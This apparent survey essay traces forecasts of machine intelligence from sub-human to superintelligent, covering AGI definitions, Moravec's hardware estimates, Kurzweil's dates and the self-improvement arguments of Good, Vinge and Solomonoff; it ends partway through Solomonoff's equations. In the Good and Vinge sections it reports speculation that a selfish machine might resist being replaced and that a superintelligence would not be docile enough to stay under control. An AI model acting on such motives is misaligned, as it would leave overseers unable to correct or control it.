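# From sub-human to human-level to post-human machine intelligence: the stages futurists proposed, the obstacles they named and how fast they expected the change

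## What sub-human, human-level and post-human mean for a machine

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Since the 1960s, forecasters have tended to sort machines into three levels. A sub-human machine can do less than a person can, or does one job superbly and nothing else. A human-level machine does most mental tasks about as well as people do. A post-human machine far outperforms people at nearly all of them. Forecasters disagree about when machines will reach the human level and how long they will then take to reach the post-human level.

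The usual name for human-level AI is *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not count, because it is not general. A machine far above the human level in virtually all domains is a *superintelligence*, or ASI (artificial superintelligence). *Takeoff* is the passage from AGI to ASI, and its speed is the time the passage takes, which might be days or generations. Most arguments for a fast takeoff rely on *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which AI improves AI and each gain helps to produce the next. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, includes in this loop AI systems that automate a laboratory's research or that write or select the next model's training data, as well as the program rewriting its own code that people often picture.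 If the loop speeds up as it runs, the result is an *intelligence explosion*.

### The human level

"Human-level" is the hardest of these terms to define. According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of the earlier use. Legg meant a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, which leaves open which tasks and which people count. In the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions, including Legg's, and proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold.

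The scheme rates a system on two dimensions. *Performance* is how well the system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which it performs that well, and is either narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
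|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
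| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None; this would be ASI |

The examples are three years old and outdated, but later work has kept the thresholds. A system's rating is the level it reaches on *most* tasks, so it may do much better on some. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, and therefore Emerging overall. They did not list the tasks and declined to specify how large a share counts as "most". They thought it would be very high, though probably not 100%, since individual people are not good at everything either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the two-way split between narrow and general and proposed five degrees of generality instead. The objection has some force, because a system that handles law, medicine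 and programming but nothing else falls somewhere between narrow and general.

A Competent AGI has to match the median *skilled* adult, so its English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. Probably no living person meets this standard across most tasks, because the median tax lawyer is not also a median programmer and a median translator. Genewein and colleagues describe AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, at the median level on most cognitive tasks, and they equate this with Competent AGI, although Competent AGI is strictly the harder standard to meet.

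Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a broader comparison group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These people would take the same tests as the machine, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The tests would cover ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). The result for each faculty would be the share of the sample that the machine outperforms. A machine above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample. They expect that a machine below the median on even one faculty would struggle with at least some real work. So far this is only a plan, and they consider the existing tests too patchy to carry it out, particularly for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

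Other definitions require performance well above the median person's. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues match that to their Exceptional level, two levels above Competent, where they put Legg's description. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) separates a weak sense of AGI (the average human), a partial one (human experts, on most tasks) and a full one (expert level or better on roughly all intellectual tasks, without supervision). When two forecasters give dates for AGI that are ten years apart, part of the difference may come from how they define the term.

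*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines "human-level" AI by the capabilities that well-educated individuals frequently have. It distinguishes this from "economy-level" AI, which would match the pooled knowledge of all those individuals. A machine could therefore be human-level by this definition and still lack the specialised know-how that most employers pay for.

Definitions also differ on whether AGI requires physical skills. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, once included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among five tests of AGI. Morris and colleagues argue that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* likewise omits motor skill and touch, while Burnell and colleagues list motor control among the abilities they would assess. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that if physical skills are required, an AI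 system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. In its plain sense, human-level AI is a system that does most thinking tasks about as well as a typical person. Authors who use the term for a system that matches an expert or a whole profession, or for a robot, mean something harder to build.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. It adds that humans fail at things that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic, so human ability is not "general" in any formal sense. This seems right as an objection to a mathematical definition, but forecasters don't need one. If they name a sample of people, a set of tests and a percentile, others can check their claim, even if they would have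 picked a different sample.

### Superintelligence

Most writers use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, from the late 1990s, defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions exclude AlphaFold because it only predicts protein shapes, although it does so better than any scientist.

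Bostrom compared the machine with individual minds, as does Level 5 on the ladder, but Genewein and colleagues compare it with organisations. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. It does so on virtually every task, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of that many experts is about the size of a large corporation or an entire specialised research field. They restrict the experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, which would keep raising the human standard. In the extreme case, people could match any ASI by first building an ASI and handing it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered but set aside a stricter test, under which a machine counts as superintelligent once the help of a large group of humans adds practically nothing to its performance.

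The gap between the median individual and a research field is wide. Genewein and colleagues concede that a machine at expert level across a broad set of tasks would fall between these two markers and would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. The exact thresholds matter little to them because they treat intelligence as a continuum, using a formal measure from Legg and Marcus Hutter that averages performance over all computable tasks. But the thresholds greatly affect how fast a takeoff appears to be. Suppose two forecasters expect the same machines in the same years. One measures takeoff from the median person to a machine that outdoes a research field, while the other measures it from a good expert to the first machine that beats every individual. The first forecaster will report a longer takeoff, and they will appear to disagree about the future.

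### Above and below the human level at once

In practice, a machine's abilities are at different levels, a profile researchers call "jagged", but both markers assume that they can share one level. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a model with superhuman coding ability that repeatedly failed at a task about chess endgames. It had already imported chess software that could have checked whether its proposed positions were valid, but it still did not change its approach after several failures. A much weaker programmer might well have thought to check the positions with that software. The paper attributes the failure to missing metacognition, which is plausible, but one case is hardly proof.

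Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest a way to put numbers on the unevenness. For each task, take the model's score $x$, subtract the human average $\mu$, and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the human scores, which measures how widely people differ:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A result of 0 is average human performance, and each whole number is one standard deviation above or below it. Extreme values are capped, at 3 for example, so that one exceptional skill does not dominate the rest. The worked example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, the human average was 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model scored 13.20. That gives $z = 1.99$, or about the top 3% of the human competitors. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require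 inferring a rule from a few examples, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, so $z = -1.02$, roughly the bottom 16%. The mathematics comparison was with experts and the puzzle comparison was with a more ordinary group, so using the same population for both would probably widen the gap between the two results.

The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the same puzzles, above the human average, and also improved in mathematics. Morris and colleagues track such changes with a "jaggedness index", the standard deviation of a model's $z$-scores across tasks, which fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models. Because it covers only two tasks, this comparison illustrates the method but is weak evidence about Gemini. The improvement does show that a particular weakness can be a poor guide to what machines will fail at a year later.

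In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall called the idea of human equivalence misleading, because some AI abilities were already beyond the human scale and others had not reached it. He gave chess as an example of an ability beyond it, and reading and writing, which have since become strengths of language models, as examples of abilities that lagged. Genewein and colleagues argue that today's models already beat people at many things and lack only breadth, so the first system broad enough to count as AGI will be far better than people at much of what it does. On this account, a machine is never simply the equal of a person, because by the time its weaker abilities catch up and it counts as "human-level", its stronger ones are far past that level.

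*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that there is no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, and that governments should instead watch for specific dangerous abilities, such as expert virology or fully autonomous AI research. That may be good policy advice, but the claim goes a little too far as a statement about measurement, because one can still check whether a system's lowest score has passed some human level, as the ten-faculty proposal does.

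### The word "post-human"

A separate problem with "post-human" is that most people who use it are not talking about machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "Post-Human era" for the time after the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. AI was only one of the ways he thought this era might begin. Two of the four routes he listed would enhance people, either through computer interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent or through biological improvement of the human intellect. Hall notes that "posthuman", like "transhuman", generally refers to modified humans and not to AI, which is partly why he made up his own series of terms, from "hypohuman" to "hyperhuman". Applied to a machine, "post-human" can only mean intelligence beyond the human range, and "superintelligent" is usually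 the safer word.

Writers disagree about how the two transitions would happen. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil base their timetables on computing power because they expect human-level machines to follow once hardware rivals the brain. The statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and Vinge held that the step from human-level to post-human intelligence would be short because machines would be able to improve machines. Hall expects a more gradual change spread across many systems, none of which could upset the world in its early stages. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, denies that there is a single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could keep accelerating for long enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

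## The view that computing power sets the timetable

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was a student at Stanford University, trying to make a computer judge distances from pairs of camera images. The laboratory's mainframe was far too slow, and he concluded that a machine would need vastly more speed and memory to do the work of a whole nervous system. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his supervisor John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked only ideas. McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

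Moravec argues that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. If so, machine minds will arrive in roughly the year that hardware as powerful as the brain becomes affordable. The obvious evidence against him in the 1990s was that AI had not kept pace with decades of enormous improvement in computers. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, answers that AI researchers never got the faster computers. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the field spread its money over more and cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). That figure then doubled yearly and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the United States.

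### From the retina to the whole brain

To say how much power is enough, Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job a programmer could also do. He picked the retina, at the back of the eye, because physiologists understand it well and because he had spent years writing vision programs that do similar work. He set out the calculation in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, an article of 1999 that he updated in 2008. The retina watches about a million small regions of the image and checks each one for an edge or a movement about ten times a second. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for one such check. Matching the retina therefore takes

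$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The circuitry that does this work weighs about 0.02 grams. A brain weighs about 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much. If a gram of brain computes as much as a gram of retina, the whole brain is worth

$$10^9 \times 75{,}000 = 7.5 \times 10^{13}$$

instructions per second, which Moravec rounds up to 100 trillion, or 100 million MIPS. This is the power that efficient programs would need to get the same results as a brain. Simulating every neuron would probably take much more.

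Scaling by weight is the weak step, and Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, calls it "a risky extrapolation". In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscience researcher, objected that the retina is unusually regular and flat, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He preferred to count neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which gives 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's estimate might be too small, but by this count it is too large. Counting signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, he got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so volume or weight is the better measure.

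Sandberg's lowest and highest figures for the brain differ by a factor of ten thousand, or about 13 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, the two figures imply dates about 13 years apart. As long as the doubling continues, even a huge disagreement about the brain changes the predicted date only modestly.

Moravec also checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and a general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match it. This is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of a thirtieth. The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

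### From brainpower to a date

Moravec thought the date depended on the price of computing power. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the 100 million MIPS he estimated for the brain, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one to imitate a single person. Human-like machines would make economic sense once the computers needed to run them cost about $1,000. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Extending that trend, he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

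Moravec had earlier hoped for much faster progress. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from the late 1970s, he estimated that computers were a million times too weak to match the brain. He thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never came. He also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power, from a trillion operations per second in 1974 to 10 trillion by the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s, when he switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes.

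Moravec's later articles all give the remaining wait as two or three decades. In 2000 he judged personal computers a million times too weak. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) put the gap at a factor of 100,000, and the 2008 article put it at 10,000. As the gap closed, the wait should have shortened too. Ten-thousandfold growth takes 13 years at the pace of the 1990s and 27 years at the older pace of one doubling every two years, so by 2008 he was in effect assuming a slower rate.

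### Lizards, mice, monkeys and people

Moravec expected useful robots well before hardware reached human-level computing power, and he sorted them into four generations. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) illustrates the differences between the generations with a robot that bangs its elbow while making beef Stroganoff in someone's kitchen.

| Generation | Comparable animal | MIPS (2008 version) | What happens in the kitchen |
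|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 20,000 | The robot follows its program and goes on banging its elbow |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | Each knock lowers the weight of the action that led to it, until the robot chops with its other hand |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | The robot rehearses in a simulation first and then cooks without a knock |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | The robot can also reason in the abstract about the task |

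Reasoning comes last because the robots retrace animal evolution, even though Moravec thought it was among the easiest things to compute, an idea now known as *Moravec's paradox*. In 1991 he estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and at proving theorems, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving. He argued that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and have evolved superb machinery for both, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought people are bad at abstract thought without noticing, because until recently they had no competition. He expected conventional AI to perfect reasoning separately, so that engineers could join it to a robot body that already understood its surroundings.

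The dates vary from version to version. In *Robots*, a talk from the early 2000s, Moravec puts a frog-like stage in 2015, before the lizard stage.

| Version | Lizard | Mouse or larger mammal | Monkey | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1991 | 2000–2010 | 2010–2020 | 2020–2030 | 2030–2040 |
| Moravec, early 2000s | 2020 | 2030 | No date | By mid-century |
| Moravec, 2003 | 2020 | About 2033 | About 2043 | About 2053 |
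| Scientific American, 2008 | 2010 | No date | No date | 2040 |

The last row probably repeats an older forecast rather than showing renewed optimism. Moravec updated the article's hardware figures for 2008 but seems to have left the forecast unchanged, although by 2003 he had already moved the date for lizard-level machines to 2020.

His animal comparisons also changed over time. He estimated that a reptile's mind needed 1,000 MIPS in 1991, 5,000 in 2000, 10,000 in 2003 and 20,000 in 2008. In 2003 he matched a personal computer to a guppy, whose brain he put at 0.01 grams. Five years later computers were about ten times faster, but he still matched them to a guppy, this time putting its brain at 0.1 grams. The comparisons suggest the kind of behaviour he had in mind, but they are too loose to test a forecast against.

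### Kurzweil's two dates

Ray Kurzweil also starts from the power of the brain and the price of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he put the brain at $10^{16}$ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Yet he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020, about ten years before Moravec expected it to buy the smaller amount. He based this forecast on what he calls the *law of accelerating returns*. He argues that the rate of growth rises because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next and a growing industry attracts more money. When one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He expected progress in integrated circuits to slow down by 2020 and thought nanotubes were the most likely successor.

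The rest of the path to 2029 is about software. Kurzweil expected brain scanners to become sharp enough for researchers to build a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. With that model and cheap hardware, he expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing with one by text could not tell it from a person. He extended the hardware curve to 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all the human brains of 2005 combined. That is his date for the "singularity", which TIME describes as a merger of people with AI through brain-computer interfaces, but not for the first superhuman machine. According to the legal news site JD Supra's review of his 2024 book, he expects AI to become "profoundly superhuman" suddenly, once it equals the best experts in every field.

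Losey (2024) reports in *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* that Kurzweil keeps both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In an interview that year with the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil said that 2029 would probably prove too late and that he was sticking with 2045. However, he has not always predicted the same thing for 2029. Passing for human in conversation is much easier than matching the top experts in all fields, and a machine could do it years earlier.

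The forecaster Theodore Modis objected that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long, and that growth follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology but argues that a succession of S-curves adds up to an exponential. This has happened in the past, but that doesn't guarantee that the next technology will be ready when the current one stalls.

### Hardware without software

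A fast computer with no suitable program is no more intelligent than a slow one. The economist Robin Hanson pressed Moravec on this in the 1998 exchange. Moravec's examples of progress were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because those fields required so much computing. These researchers worked on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, faster processors would not help them much.

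Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson noticed that this was a large concession, since the knowledge might not become available as quickly as the hardware. Moravec then granted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers enormous machines overnight, but held that under current conditions computing power was "the pacing factor".

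Moravec backed this up with a toy model. A thousand researchers have 100 MIPS each, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, so they succeed in year 20. If the funder dismisses all but ten of them and spends the savings on computers, those ten have enough power by year 14. He doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error by then. This makes the amount of research a second condition, alongside hardware, and he had no estimate of how much was needed. But he had reason to think the amount was manageable, because evolution had produced human intelligence by blind trial, in at most about $10^{18}$ survival experiments by his count, and engineers had already retraced much of the route.

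Kurzweil answered the objection by proposing to copy the brain. The neuroscientist David Linden replied that data about the brain may grow exponentially, but understanding of it grows only linearly. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen made a related criticism.

Later events favoured Moravec more than Kurzweil. Language models acquired their terabytes of knowledge by training on text, which mainly required computing power, and not from brain scans. In the 1980s the Cyc project had set out to type in common sense by hand, a task expected to take over a hundred million logical sentences. Computing could help remove Hanson's second bottleneck after all, at least where people had already written the knowledge down. Few people have written down how it feels to pick up a wet glass, which may help to explain why robots have lagged.

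### The record so far

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year over the long run. At that rate, the 10,000-fold gap he saw in 2008 closes in about 2031, near his "before 2030". The gap has already closed by a more generous measure, which counts simple arithmetic operations instead of the general-purpose instructions he counted. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2025 for $2,000 performs about 100 trillion such operations per second. Kurzweil was too optimistic. He expected $1,000 to buy $10^{16}$ calculations per second in 2020, but at 1.5 times a year that happens in about 2042.

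The $1,000 threshold mattered less than either man supposed. Moravec's 1998 paper describes large computers "at the factory" training programs on large data sets, so that manufacturers could copy the results into millions of cheaper machines. AI companies now work in much the same way. But if one costly training run can serve millions of users, it makes sense to spend far more than $1,000 on it, and his reason for ruling out supercomputers no longer holds. Capable AI could therefore arrive before cheap brain-sized hardware.

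Moravec was partly right about the order in which machines would acquire human skills. His 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape that rising water slowly floods. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks, which he expected the water to cover within half a century. Machines did become capable at mathematics early. Genewein and colleagues list work that AI systems had produced by 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But language models became fluent in conversation, which belongs with social interaction on the peaks, long before robots became good at manual tasks.

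Moravec's prediction that robots would develop through four generations fared worse. He imagined that a third-generation robot, asked why there were candles on the table, would say it had put them there because its owner liked candlelit dinners. Chatbots can now discuss such motives fluently without having gone through his lizard, mouse and monkey stages.

Physical robots in 2026 are still strongest at narrow jobs. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, which is a real advance in perception and movement. In the home, the clearest success is a vacuum cleaner that maps the house, recharges itself and empties its own dust, which the American company iRobot released in 2018. Moravec had tentatively predicted such a product for 2010 in his talk. General-purpose household robots have only begun to reach customers. When the robotics company 1X opened orders for its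 $20,000 humanoid NEO in late 2025, it planned for human operators to guide the machine remotely through chores it had not yet learned. Moravec expected his first generation of robots to run programs for almost any simple chore, and he thought customers would want them to work for six months between failures.

He had said it would count against his view if any human or animal skill eluded robots that had enough computing power. The lizard is the fairest test because it is the least demanding. Desktop computers reached his 20,000 MIPS around 2010, but more than fifteen years later engineers are still working on the chores, so the hardware alone was plainly not enough. Engineers may simply have needed better training methods and much more data on physical movement as well. The failure doesn't show that brains contain some ingredient computers lack, though he thought it might look that way.

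### Effective compute

The modern form of the argument drops the comparison with the brain and counts software as part of the trend. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates into one figure for *effective compute*, meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the programs that use it:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

The 1.5 is the annual improvement in hardware per dollar, the only factor Moravec extrapolated. The 2.5 is the annual growth in spending on AI hardware over the last decade. The 3 is the gain from better algorithms, which each year cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third. Genewein and colleagues round the product down to 10. Ten years at this rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They call the rate conservative because the algorithmic factor alone is about 6 in one newer estimate, but they stress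 that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

The forecast assumes that all three trends continue, but growth in spending is the most likely to stop. Spending that grows 2.5-fold each year is nearly ten thousand times higher after ten years, and no economy could sustain that growth for long, even without shortages of chips or electricity. Genewein and colleagues also work out what happens if spending stops growing. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed computing task by at least a factor of four each year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

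This makes existing abilities cheap, but it doesn't show when new ones will appear. The algorithmic factor comes largely from measuring how much less computing it takes to repeat an old result, such as the image-recognition score of a well-known 2012 program. It only partly answers the old objection about software, because doing a known task with less computing is different from finding out how to do an unsolved one. Genewein and colleagues do not settle how ability depends on computing. If each new step in ability needs ten times the computing of the last, a tenfold rise every year yields one step a year, but if ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold every year. They do not include forecasts about robotics.

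## The view that self-improvement makes the last step short

I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Solomonoff thought progress would speed up once machines reached the human level, because machines as capable as people could take over the work of designing machines. The speed of human thought would then no longer limit progress. If hardware sets the pace instead, machines that reach the human level just go on improving at the rate at which computers get cheaper.

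### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out an early version of this view in a short essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He took the main problem to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that anyone who managed this could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, at many times the expense, and that a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At this stage, Good expected an "explosive" development of science, meaning far faster than ever before.

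The remark about the baby Newton gives a second reason to expect a short last step. If only a little more engineering separates a genius from an ordinary person, a machine will not stay near the human level for long, whoever is improving it. Good offered no evidence for his small percentage, but he may have been thinking that a genius's brain is built much like anyone else's.

The better-known version came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argues roughly as follows:

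1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

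If such a machine can exist, the argument holds as far as step 3, because a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity also outdoes them at engineering. Step 4 doesn't follow automatically, since a machine that designs better than people do may still be unable to design anything better than itself. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers offers an argument for this step. He reasons that if people designed the first machine, then a machine that is better at design than people can design something better than that first machine. The same reasoning applies to each later machine.

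Even with this repair, the argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. A thousand generations of machines, each slightly better than the last and taking ten years to develop, would satisfy every premise.

Good pointed out in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to build a much better one to replace it, even if it could. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. A brain with too many neurons might run into problems of organisation that it couldn't overcome, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large.

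Good was wrong about when the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. These errors don't test his claim about what would happen after such a machine was built.

### Vinge's window

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge quotes Good's last step with a condition that Chalmers omits when quoting it. The machine has to be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge did not expect docility, and thought such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

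Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Two start from machines. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or a large computer network and its users might wake up together. The other two enhance people, through computer interfaces or biology. Vinge thought it very likely that enhancing people would be easier than building an AI from scratch, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Having several routes made him more confident of the outcome, because if one failed, the others would still be open.

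All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date on the same steady trend as Moravec. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making that prediction for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. That period has about four years left, and a machine that only equalled people would not fulfil the prediction.

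He argued from an analogy with evolution that the change would be fast. Animals adapt and "invent" often no faster than natural selection allows, because every variant has to be tried out in the world. People can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would depart as far from the human past as humans have from the lower animals. They would also use that speed to create more intelligent machines, on a shorter timescale each time. He imagined that the world would already be post-human a month or two after the event, or perhaps a day or two.

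Vinge's analogy is a good reason to think that a new way of searching for solutions can bring an enormous jump in speed, because one already has. But it is no reason to expect the change to take days rather than decades. Vinge doesn't calculate how long it would take, and an engineer who thinks of a bridge in an afternoon may still need years to get it built.

Vinge calls a human-like mind running at very high speed *weakly superhuman*. A *strongly superhuman* mind would be a different and better kind of mind, though he found it hard to say how it would differ. He suggests that a thousand years of dog life, run at enormous speed, may not add up to one human insight. If he is right, faster chips alone will not take machines very far past the human level, and self-improvement must also produce better designs.

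He also wrote that if engineers could not automate the design work behind better hardware, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never come. Progress did not level off when he said it might, and Google DeepMind estimates that computing power per dollar still grows by about half each year. This is consistent with his forecast but doesn't confirm it, because hardware can keep getting cheaper without leading to a runaway.

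### Solomonoff's seven milestones

Eight years before Vinge's essay, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) divided the whole development of machine intelligence into stages and estimated the time between them.

| Milestone | What it consists of | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting, which opened the modern phase of AI | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including learning and the forming of new concepts | 1 to 50 years after 1985, with 2 to 25 much more likely |
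| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | With D, perhaps only 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and store most of the content in usable form | With C |
| E | Problem solving near the human level in the fields the machine is designed for, such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | A capacity near that of the entire computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
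| G | A capacity many times that of the community | About 11 years more |

Solomonoff considered B the critical bottleneck. Too few people were working on general theory, and the commercial success of *expert systems* (programs containing many facts about one field) was drawing bright graduate students away from it. C was also some way off. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields but had not found good rules of thumb for its own use.

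If "a few years" means three, Solomonoff's intervals put Milestone G between 2015 and 2069, or between 2016 and 2044 on the range he thought much more likely for B. Nearly all of this uncertainty is about how long machines will take to reach the human level. He allowed about 21 years from E to G in either case. That is a slow takeoff compared with Vinge's "month or two", although people often cite Solomonoff for an infinitely fast one.

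About half of the 21 years is spent making copies. Training the first Milestone E machine would be very expensive, but the next would cost little to train because its owner could copy the first one's memory, so the remaining cost is hardware. Solomonoff guessed that a computer with the power of a brain cost about $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve every four years. He estimated that at most several thousand creative people were advancing computer science, so he treated 10,000 machines as equivalent to that community. That many machines would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and about $100 million forty years later.

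### Solomonoff's equations

To model the step from F to G, Solomonoff assumed that the machines would speed up the fall in the price of computing. In his model, $c$ is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and $x$ is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both change with time $t$, measured in years, and both equal 1 at the start. Spending on artificial researchers is constant at $R$, where $R = 1means that one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community.

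The community grows by whatever the money buys:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx$$

The price of computing falls faster when more researchers work on it:

$$\frac{d(\ln x)}{dt} = Ac$$

A community of the original size doubles $x$ every four years, so the constant $A$ is $(\ln 2)/4 = 0.1733$. A community twice as large would double $x$ every two years.

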